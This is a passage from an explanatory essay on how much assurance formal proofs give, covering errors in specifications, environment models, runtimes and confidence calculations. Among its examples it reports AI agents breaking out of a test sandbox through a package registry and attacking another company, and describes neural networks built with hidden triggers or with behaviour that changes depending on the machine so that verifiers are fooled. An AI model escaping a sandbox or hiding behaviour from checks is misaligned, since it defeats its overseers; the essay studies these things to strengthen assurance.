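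In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) randomly picked five successful results for each programming language and data source and read them by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Many of the translation faults arose when the team converted specifications from one verification language to another.

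AI provers can expose weak formal statements by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid proof of the formal statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial.

### Specifications written by AI

For small programs, AI models may already write better specifications than the people who built the benchmarks. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write specifications for 188 of VERINA's tasks and judged five of the final specifications (2.6%) wrong, compared with 8.5% of VERINA's own, though their breakdown of the errors by type lists only three. In Sosso and colleagues' study, Claude found a fault in its own specification in 10 of 161 cases, and in only 2 after it received written guidelines and examples.

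These comparisons somewhat favour the AI systems, because AI models did much of the judging. The benchmark's human writers often made slips in Lean's notation, such as writing "and" for "if" (15 specifications) or misplacing brackets (12). Claude's mistakes were nearly all about meaning, and most were missing constraints. Missing constraints are a concern because a program can usually still satisfy the specification, so the proof is likely to succeed despite the error.

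At least one larger project still needed close human supervision. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes how people and Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a branch of statistics in about 30,000 lines of Lean. The people planned the proofs and broke the theorems into smaller steps, and the AI wrote the formal proofs. The supervised work took about 500 hours and exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated. An AI that reviewed its own statements without this supervision would be a poor second leg of an assurance argument, because it might repeat its original mistakes.

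AI models also choose different parts of a formalisation to work on than people do. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine human projects in Lean, asked an AI agent to continue the work at each step, and compared its edits with what people did next. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions and theorems the agents modified contained an explicit marker for a missing proof, compared with 19% of those that people modified. People were at least eight times as likely to delete something, and the agents tended to leave theorems with unusual statements alone.

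This does not show that the agents' statements were less accurate, because Gyevnár and DeDeo did not measure accuracy. But nothing marks a statement as wrong, and fixing one often means deleting or rewriting it. An agent told only to continue will probably work on filling gaps in the proofs, so someone has to ask separately for a review of the statements.

### Methods for finding the errors

Independent formalisation can expose errors in a specification. Two people or AI systems write specifications from the same description, and a prover tries to show that they are equivalent. In Sosso and colleagues' study, at least one AI-written specification matched the reference for 73 of CLEVER's tasks, and 68 of those references were sound. Agreement appears to be much stronger evidence that a specification is right than a successful proof about a program. However, the figures overstate the difference,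 because a match was one of the reasons for classifying a reference as sound.

Agreement with the reference can also be meaningless, as in two cases where Claude proved its specification equivalent to a flawed reference only because no program could satisfy either. For 13 tasks, the two specifications disagreed without either being wrong, because the description had more than one reasonable meaning and each followed a different one. An engineer would want to know about such cases, since the system's users may not read the description as the programmer did.

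Sanity theorems, which Rushby recommended for checking axioms, also guard against specifications that are impossible or empty. For the valve, an engineer could prove that at least one controller meets the specification and that a controller that does nothing violates it. Trying to prove the second theorem would have exposed the vacuous formula about the silent alarm. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for whole verified programs, addresses impossible specifications by letting an AI system submit a machine-checked proof that the reference program breaks its specification, that no program could meet a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another.

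Engineers can also test a specification without any program. Feng and colleagues checked that each specification accepted the known correct answers, then searched for a different answer that it also accepted. If a task has only one right answer, accepting a second means that the specification is too weak. This weakness accounted for 28 of the 34 problems they reported in the two benchmarks. The tests that found 13 errors in VERINA took nine minutes, while an AI prover took about eight hours to check the same benchmark.

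However, testing missed some AI-written specifications that wrongly forbade valid outputs, because no test case included those outputs. The testing software can also cause apparent failures. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 apparent failures of AI-written specifications for VERINA. In 357 of them, the testing software had reported an error, and there was not enough evidence to show that the other 112 were real mistakes.

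A counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, AI models wrote a standard algorithm for finding the largest possible flow through a network. The specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition, so the standard algorithm failed. The system held the specification fixed and had the model change the program until the proof succeeded. Li and colleagues present this as a bug that the proof caught, but if the users had wanted the textbook behaviour, the process would have made a correct program wrong.

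Finally, AI models can compare a formal statement with its description. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, had one model translate each formal statement back into English without seeing the original description. Six AI jurors then compared the two English versions, and another six looked for trivial ways to satisfy the formal statement. A statement passed only if, on each check, at least two of the three jurors from each of two model families approved it.

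Several studies allow a rough estimate of how many errors such methods catch.

| Method | Known errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Testing CLEVER's specifications | 80 | At most 17 |
| Testing AI-written specifications that an AI judge had passed | 7 | 2 |
| Trying to prove programs against CLEVER's references | 81 | 39 to 44, depending on the AI system |
| Comparing CLEVER's references with specifications by GPT-5.4 and by Kimi | 81 | 76 and 62 |
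| GPT-5.2 checking a set of 92 benchmark problems for six types of error | Labels from earlier corrections | 91% |

The CLEVER rows count only errors found in Sosso and colleagues' audit, so both columns omit any error that all the AI systems missed. The last row comes from Ammanamanchi and colleagues. Its detection rate is high, but only 24% of GPT-5.2's warnings were correct. *Fyan* (2026) used a more structured comparison and had fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 39 of 150 statements that experts considered faithful. That many false alarms is acceptable for a safety-critical specification, since a person can dismiss each one in minutes.

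These rates make it possible to estimate what an audit achieves. Suppose 20% of specifications contain an error after human review, an AI audit catches 90% of the errors, and people correctly repair the ones it catches. About 2% of the specifications would still be wrong. A second audit would reduce this to 0.2% if it also caught 90% of the errors that the first one missed. But two models that read the same description will probably miss some of the same errors, which would make the second audit less effective.

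The estimate also applies mainly to errors in formalisation. Browning's group found missing assumptions in seven published theorems partly because the theorems were false without them, and an auditor can detect that. A forgotten safety requirement usually causes no such detectable error. If nobody wrote down that the valve must also work in maintenance mode, the remaining requirements are still consistent, the formula can match them, and the proof can be valid. To find the omission, someone has to know how operators use the vessel.

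## How often the environment model and the unverified code are wrong

The environment model includes assumptions about all the software and hardware that the proof leaves out, and about how operators use the vessel. The valve example used an invented figure of 10⁻² for the doubt about this model. Researchers who search verified systems for bugs find most of them in this model's assumptions, where verified code interacts with something unverified.

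### Where a proof stops

A theorem about a deployed system has the form "if E, then S", where S is the specification and E is the list of environment assumptions. If any assumption in E is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer gives a reason to believe S. The list can be long. If it has twenty assumptions, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 2%.

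Some of the assumptions concern the code that calls the verified part. Suppose a function returns character number i from a block of 20, and its proof assumes that i is between 0 and 19. A caller that passes 20 makes the function read whatever lies next in memory. *CBMC as proof*, a tutorial for a tool that verifies C programs, suggests testing or proving such an assumption at every call to the function. The functions in the tutorial's own library check the range themselves, which removes the assumption.

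Other assumptions concern the layers beneath the program. The compiler has to translate the program faithfully, the language's runtime has to supply the memory the program asks for, and the operating system has to write to disk what it reports having written. The Ethereum Foundation publishes a list of such assumptions for proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. It covers a formal model of the RISC-V processor design, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own code into Lean, and any later processing of the result.

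Some projects have no reliable link between the program and its model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software library in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish that the code is correct. If Claude mistranslates the code into Lean, the proof is about a different program.

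False assumptions are more dangerous when a system has attackers, because attackers look for such assumptions. Kang and Kim give the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but had not formally verified it. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. Kang and Kim argue that a sandbox works only if every way out passes through its monitor, so a proof about the monitor would not have established that assumption.

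### Searches for bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. They reviewed the code, tested the running systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified layer that connects the protocol (the rules by which the servers coordinate) to the network and the disk. The other five were in specifications and verification tools. None was in the verified protocols.

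The false assumptions behind the shim bugs were ordinary ones. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make the data inconsistent, because the proof covered only networks that never duplicate packets, and the real one sometimes does. In Verdi, a large packet could crash a server, and a crash while the server was saving its state could lose data. The team then built a toolkit to test these interfaces, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

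Compilers allow a comparison between verified and unverified code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and looked for differences in the output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Its wrong-code bugs were in parts the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. After the developers fixed these bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong-code bugs in CompCert.

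CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor was also wrong. One instruction stores a memory offset in a 16-bit field, so the offset can't be lower than −32,768, but the model had no such limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which was correct according to its proof but impossible on the chip. The assembler, an unverified program that runs after CompCert, rejected it.

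Cryptographic libraries have the same weak points. According to Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), libcrux, a library with verified components, gave wrong results on some ARM processors in 2025. The fault was in an unverified wrapper around a processor instruction. Cryptographers often write such wrappers for speed, and proofs usually take their behaviour as given.

### lean-zip

The fuzzing of lean-zip in April 2026 was a small but clean experiment. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

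Kiran Gopinathan describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent searching for bugs would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

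One bug was in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a header size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the processor can hold in one register, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting the memory beyond them. This is the same kind of error as in the valve controller's one-byte pressure reading, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

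The theorems were still true, so some readers objected to the post's title. But someone whose computer crashes on a malicious file has no reason to care which layer was at fault. The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

A file that claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes would almost never arise by accident, so with ordinary users the bug adds almost nothing to the probability of failure on demand. An attacker who knows about it, however, can trigger it every time. The 105 million executions don't show which figure applies. By the rule of three, they would support an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ memory errors per execution in the verified code, but only for inputs drawn the way the fuzzers drew them.

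The string-function defect that Trail of Bits reported in Lean could also have made a verified program misbehave, because the proof would apply to the function's logical definition while the computer ran the compiled one. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report, but took five days to remove the remaining mismatch between the two definitions.

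### Proofs about 123 libraries

Proving properties of the compiled program instead of its source code removes the compiler from the trusted base. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that took this approach, using libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software.

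A fuzz test in OSS-Fuzz has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a sequence of bytes to a library. Claude turned the expected result of the test into a formal specification and wrote a proof, which Rocq's kernel checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Each shows that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their code). The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a typical proof has about 600,000.

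The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. If the model had been limited to smaller inputs or less memory, a proof could have succeeded with the bug still there.

The machine in the proofs is a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget, running a model of Linux. Each program has a single thread and is statically linked, meaning it contains all the library code it needs. Anthropic says the guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and do not make the software free of bugs.

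These limits exclude many of the ways people use such libraries. Most servers and laptops have x86 or ARM processors, and many programs run several threads at once. Compiling the same source code for an x86 server produces a different binary that the proof does not cover, so the user has to trust a compiler again. An application may also call functions that the fuzz test never calls, or call the same functions in a different order. When Claude repaired a bug and then proved the repaired version, users of the old version have no guarantee.

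Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the removal of the compiler from the trusted base but considers what remains huge, because the models of the processor and of Linux both need separate validation. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He adds that earlier verified systems such as CompCert earned trust partly because experts reviewed them and built on them for years, and that they still had bugs. Nobody can give that much attention to each of hundreds of AI-written proofs. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with trusted components that had not been public, and has invited others to check them.

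Partial coverage is common even in well-funded projects. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that an automatic tool used in the effort to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust has to skip more than 9,600 generic functions, which the compiler specialises for each type of data. Contest participants had also not solved the challenges about data shared between threads. A program that relies on a "verified" library may well be calling an unverified function.

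### Neural networks and rounding

Many proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. The property to be proved is often robustness, which means that no change to an image within some small limit alters the label the network gives it.

Rounding can make a deployed network compute a different function from the one that was verified. Suppose part of a network adds 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, and raises an alarm if the sum is above 0.5. In real arithmetic the sum is 1. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸ and the sum is 0. A proof in real arithmetic that the alarm always sounds would therefore not hold for the deployed network. The result also depends on the order of addition, since a chip that adds 10⁸ and −10⁸ first gets 1.

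In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point error can invalidate the guarantees of real verifiers. They adjusted images until the verifier could only just prove the network robust, then searched near the limit of the permitted changes. They found changes that made the running network give the wrong label, which the proof had ruled out. This worked on ordinary networks, although they had chosen the images to be borderline.

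In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger. Its weights were so large that rounding inside the verifier concealed the trigger, and the verifier reported that the network was robust. This is strictly a soundness bug, because the verifier's own calculation was wrong. A very small random change to the weights exposed the trigger.

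A verifier can avoid this by keeping track of its own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. Such a verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may output something else. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of additions on the machine running them and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

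The gap can be estimated for a network not designed to exploit it. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For a thousand numbers of size 1, that is 0.06. A proof would therefore still hold despite rounding if it showed that the right label's score leads by more than the accumulated error of all the layers. For the three numbers in the alarm example, the same formula allows an error of about 36 on a true sum of 1. The bound grows from layer to layer, so in a deep network it may be too loose for any proof to succeed.

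Rounding error is a small part of the doubt about a neural network, because a dirty camera lens can change an image far more than rounding can. But engineers could remove this part, for example by using integer arithmetic and proving the property for exactly the operations the chip performs.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can also check its environment assumptions while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) describes how to derive such a check from the model used in the proof. One of its examples, simplified here, is a water tank that has a capacity of m litres and currently contains x litres. Once per cycle, which lasts at most ε seconds, a controller chooses an inflow f between 0 and (m − x)/ε litres per second. The level t seconds into the cycle is x + f × t. Since t is at most ε, the level cannot exceed x + (m − x) = m, so the tank never overflows.

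That proof assumes that the water really enters at the rate the controller chose. At the end of each cycle, the monitor compares the new measured level x⁺ with the old one and checks three conditions:

0 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, and x⁺ = x + f × t.

A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model and proves that the model allows any step that satisfies them. If every step passes, the model allows the whole run, so the safety proof applies to it. If a step fails, the system switches to a fallback action such as shutting the inlet.

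Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 80, the cycle lasts one second and the controller chooses 15 litres per second. The model predicts 95 litres at the end of the cycle. A reading of 98 means something is wrong, perhaps a worn valve, and the monitor shuts the inlet with 2 litres to spare. If the controller had chosen 20, the same excess would have caused an overflow before the monitor took its reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a monitor that looks ahead. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to 5 litres per second, the controller may choose at most 15, which leaves the fallback time to act. A practical monitor also needs a tolerance for noisy sensors, which hides small errors.

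The monitor cannot check some assumptions. If the gauge always reads 10 litres too low, every measured change in level still matches the prediction, so every step passes while the tank overflows. The monitor also has no data between measurements, and it cannot check whether the fallback will work until the system needs it. Because the monitor is itself a program running on a processor, it adds its own compiler and hardware to the trusted base.

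A monitor can catch more faults when the model predicts more. A stuck gauge in the water tank is easy to detect, because the level should rise when water flows in. The pressure vessel's model allows any pressure at any time, so a sensor stuck at 5 bar never contradicts it. To detect the ice, engineers would have to add an assumption about how pressure changes when the gas is flowing, or install a second sensor on a separate pipe.

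### The size of the doubt

These studies give only a rough idea of scale, because none sampled verified systems at random and each counted only the bugs it found. Fonseca and colleagues found eleven shim bugs in three systems, or about 3.7 per system. If tests like theirs catch 13 of every 16 such bugs, an average of about 0.7 per system would remain. If the bugs are scattered at random, a system would then have about an even chance of still containing at least one. The true chance is probably higher, because the team built its testing toolkit after seeing many of the bugs it was meant to catch. To bring that chance down to 1%, testers would have to miss no more than about one bug in 370.

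If the model doubt is 0.5 instead of 0.01 and the other numbers in the valve example are unchanged, the bound on the probability of non-perfection rises from 0.02 to 0.51, and the bound on the pfd rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. At that level, the proof adds almost nothing to the calculated assurance through the probability of perfection, and nearly all the assurance comes from tests of the complete system. The proof is still useful in practice because it lets testers concentrate on the interfaces.

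A one-line controller with two assumptions should be much less likely to have a false one than a networked server, but no study gives a rate for systems that simple. Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁴ for gaps between what engineers prove and what runs remains a judgement, and he meant it for small monitors. For software that uses files, networks or a large runtime, the searches suggest that an assessor should expect at least one false assumption until someone has looked hard for one.

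The 239 proofs from Anthropic and Theorem could provide a better measurement. Engineers could run the same binaries on real RISC-V machines under real Linux, fuzz them heavily and count the programs that crash despite their proofs. If none crashed, the rule of three would put the share of programs with a detectable model error below about 1.3%. But all 239 proofs rely on the same models of the processor and of Linux, so one mistake in those models could affect every program, and the 239 results would then provide little more evidence than a single result.

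## Whether numerical probabilities of these errors are meaningful

Audits can show how often specifications or environment models turn out to be wrong, but an assessor has to judge one system. Its proof is either sound or unsound, and its specification is either right or wrong. If the assessor puts the doubt about the specification at 1%, that number cannot describe the specification alone. It might describe how often similar specifications are wrong, how confident the assessor is in this one, or an upper bound on the assessor's doubt.

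### Frequency, belief and bound

If a 1% probability of error is a frequency, it means that one in a hundred comparable specifications is wrong, and an audit can show that figure to be mistaken. For example, mathematicians reviewed 50 theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*, and AI models then found errors in 11 of them. If the reviewers had put the chance of a remaining error at 1% for each statement, they would have expected one error at most, and the AI models' findings would have shown that their estimate was too low.

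Deciding which cases are comparable is hard, and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The valve controller's specification is a formal statement that experts wrote and reviewed, like the *Annals* statements, of which 22% were wrong. It also describes a small program, like the specifications in CLEVER (50% wrong) and VERINA (at least 8.5%). More narrowly, it is a specification for a one-line safety monitor, and nobody has counted the errors in those. Narrowing the class makes its members more similar but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only this controller, so the frequency of error is 0 or 1. Rushby's imaginary population, all the programs that comparable teams might have written, is unlimited, but nobody can count the failures in it. Some errors, such as an inconsistency in the logical theory, have no reference class, because, as Kang and Kim point out,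 the theory's consistency is a single statement on which every proof in it depends.

A degree of belief can apply to a single case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that it is true, preferably one that several assessors agree on. Under this definition, past frequencies are evidence for the belief. Assessors still have to judge which frequencies are relevant, but two of them can weigh the frequencies differently without either making a mistake.

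However, a single outcome can rarely show that such a belief is wrong. If the valve fails, an assessor who gave failure a 1% chance may have been unlucky. Critics can still check whether the assessor's beliefs contradict each other, as they would if the assessor gave "the specification and the model are both right" a higher probability than "the specification is right". They can also check calibration by testing whether about 99% of the claims that the assessor holds with 99% confidence turn out to be true. This requires many claims, and deciding which ones to group together raises the reference-class problem again.

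A bound, such as "my doubt is at most 1%", requires less of the assessor than an estimate does. The assessor can take the highest frequency in any class that seems relevant. For the valve's specification that would be CLEVER's 50%, which is too high to be useful, so to get a useful one the assessor would have to argue that CLEVER is not relevant. Bounds from worst-case priors have a similar weakness because they depend on the few beliefs the assessor stated. A bound is also harder to refute than an estimate, and a bound of 100% is impossible to refute.

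Degree of belief is the only one of these meanings of probability that applies to everything in the trusted base, including the logical theory. Observed error frequencies are the best available check on those beliefs, where anyone has collected them.

### The case for numbers

The methods of Littlewood, Strigini and Bishop all express doubts about design as probabilities. One reason for doing so is that safety targets are already numerical. Suppose a regulator allows the pressure vessel one explosion in a million years. Dangerous surges occur twice a year, and a mechanical relief valve, which fails independently of the controller, misses one surge in a thousand. The controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd) must then satisfy

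2 × 10⁻³ × pfd ≤ 10⁻⁶,

so it can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. A regulator who says that the vessel meets the target is committed to this figure, even if nobody writes it down.

Decisions can also imply a probability even when no target has been set. Suppose another review of the specification would cost £20,000 and an explosion would cost £50 million. A manager who skips the review to save money is acting as if it would reduce the chance of an explosion by less than 20,000/50,000,000, or 0.04 percentage points. This gives only an upper limit on that reduction, and a manager might instead skip the review because no reviewer is available.

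The most convincing reason to state a number is that other people can criticise it. The argument at Sizewell B that 10⁻³ was a cautious claim sounded sensible until Bishop and colleagues put numbers on reasoning of that kind. Words can hide such gaps, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster as a case where numbers misled people. Engineers had worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that took too little account of this uncertainty.

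### The case against

The committee that wrote DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software, looked for a way to set numerical limits on the errors that remain after verification. It concluded that no available method gave results that anyone could trust for this purpose. Under the guidelines, therefore, reaching a software level does not imply any failure rate, and safety assessors cannot use the level as they would a hardware failure rate. DO-178C, the current version, keeps this position. The failure rates that Rushby associates with the levels are based on how serious a failure would be for the aircraft. The committee objected to the available methods, so a better method could in principle answer its objection.

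Some engineers object more fundamentally, and correctly, that design errors are not random. If a programmer types "below" for "above", the mistake stays in the program and the same reading always triggers it. But the assessor still does not know whether the mistake is there, and a probability can express that uncertainty, just as people can reasonably bet on a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The objection is stronger when an attacker may choose the inputs, as with the flaw in Lean's runtime, because no single pfd then describes the software.

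Kang and Kim argue that assurance has no degrees. They call a statement assured in a formal system if a derivation of it there is available. People must choose the system beforehand, since otherwise they could add the statement as an axiom, and the system must be consistent, since otherwise it would prove everything. A derivation either exists or does not, so no statement can be 90% assured. Software that has passed every test but has no safety proof is like what they call a "lucky guesser", because each passed test is assured but nothing is assured about the next input.

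Describing assurance as all or nothing suits proofs, because an incomplete proof does not establish its conclusion. Doubt about a deployed system can still vary in degree, because some of the conditions that Kang and Kim attach to an accepted proof cannot be established by any derivation. People can also be wrong about whether a derivation is available, as Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture showed. Even if assurance is all or nothing, an assessor's confidence that a statement is assured can vary, and the assessor has to report that confidence.

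### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

A full assurance case may contain hundreds of claims, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examines twelve such techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian belief networks and one uses weighted averages. The other six use belief functions or related methods, which leave some belief unassigned to represent ignorance. For example, an assessor might assign 0.7 to "the evidence is sufficient" and 0.1 to "it is insufficient", and leave 0.2 unassigned.

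Graydon and Holloway reproduced each paper's worked example where they could. They then changed its inputs or structure, reusing its formulas and weights where possible, and asked whether the new answer was plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three papers, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the method. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated this result by writing that all twelve techniques failed.

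One counterexample concerns a belief network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012. The network represents an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This argument is convincing only if the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list is complete. The last column of the table shows a simple alternative, multiplying that confidence by 90%.

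| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety from the network | Confidence from multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

An assessor who has almost no trust in the hazard list would still be 86.4% confident that the system is safe. To see why, let c be the confidence that the list is complete. The network's three results lie on a straight line:

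confidence in safety = 86.4% + 3.6% × c.

By the law of total probability,

P(safe) = P(safe | list complete) × c + P(safe | list incomplete) × (1 − c).

The two formulas agree if the chance of safety is 90% with a complete list and 86.4% with an incomplete one. The network therefore implies that missing a hazard hardly matters, although the assessor never said so. Multiplying assumes that a system with an incomplete list is never safe. This is too pessimistic as an estimate, since the system may happen to handle the missing hazard, but it is a valid lower bound. It would be better to ask the assessor for the chance of safety if the list is incomplete.

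Other counterexamples show that good evidence can hide bad evidence. In one, a technique based on belief functions gives an overall support of 0.801 to an argument that covers 21 equally weighted hazards. If the evidence about one hazard turns out to be nearly worthless, the support falls only to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the support drops to 0.079. This figure appears to be a slip, because it matches a calculation in which each of the three remaining hazards keeps a weight of 1/21 instead of 1/3. With the correct weights, the support is about 0.55. The technique is still sensitive to how engineers group hazards, but much less than Graydon and Holloway report.

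Another technique rates a list of hazards on criteria that include whether a different person checked it and whether there is information about the team's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn a very high rating, because that record counts as information about their competence. A third technique, which describes the frequency and severity of failures separately, gives the same result for two systems whose risks differ by a factor of about a million.

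Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service without strong, direct evidence that the techniques work. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. A counterexample shows that a technique can fail but not how often, so a technique might still do better on average than unaided judgement. Showing that it does would take experiments, and most of the papers offered only a worked example.

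They also doubted that the techniques were practical. The 2012 network needs twelve nodes and nine probabilities for every step of an argument, and an argument may have thousands of steps. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models this effort for belief networks, belief functions and a method called Certus. Certus requires the most complex decisions in the worst case but less effort on average than the other two.

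### Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest that the techniques failed because they used one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, settles soundness first. Each step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim they support must also be true. A "side-claim" states any condition that the step needs, such as that the list of hazards is complete.

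Assessors then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. For the valve, one defeater is that the pipe to the sensor can freeze. The engineers might refute it with evidence that the pipe is heated. Otherwise, they must change the argument or the valve, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Until they do one of these, every claim that depends on the doubtful one counts as unsupported. The argument is ready when assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. In 2020, *Assurance 2.0* proposed that confidence should reflect how many defeaters people have dealt with and how serious those defeaters were.

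Evidence must also distinguish a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is to take the logarithm of

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

An assessor usually has to guess how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, but Sosso and colleagues' study of CLEVER supplies both probabilities for one case. Claude's accepted proofs roughly doubled the odds that a specification was sound, so they would score only about 0.3 with base-10 logarithms. Evidence a hundred times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false would score 2.

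Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability for the whole argument only after these checks. They use it to compare arguments and to decide where more work would help, and in 2024 they wrote that the absolute values have little significance. At that time they usually multiplied the confidences of the supporting claims. Three claims at 95% give 86%, but deleting one raises the result to 90%, so a case can appear stronger when it has less support. In December 2025 they stopped recommending multiplication for general use. In their new method, the rule depends on why a step has several supporting claims.

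| Relation between the supporting claims | Rule |
|---|---|
| Independent lines of support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by risk |
| One covers everything that another covers | Take the higher confidence |
| A chain in which every claim must hold | Multiply the confidences or add the doubts |

The method then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say this method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their main defence is that assessors would reject an argument with 0.1% confidence in its side-claim as unsound before anyone calculated anything. They also reply that hazards are seldom grouped arbitrarily. If the weights are based on risk, splitting a hazard in two would indeed leave their total unchanged.

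The new rules can still give implausible answers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim is that a program has no unreachable code. Tests support it with 95% confidence and static analysis with 90%, so the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough is 90%, which reduces the overall confidence to 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.6%. Adding the static analysis has therefore lowered confidence below the 95% from tests alone. The rule counts confidence in the claim as zero if the side-claim is false, but the tests would presumably still support the claim with 95% confidence. Including that possibility gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

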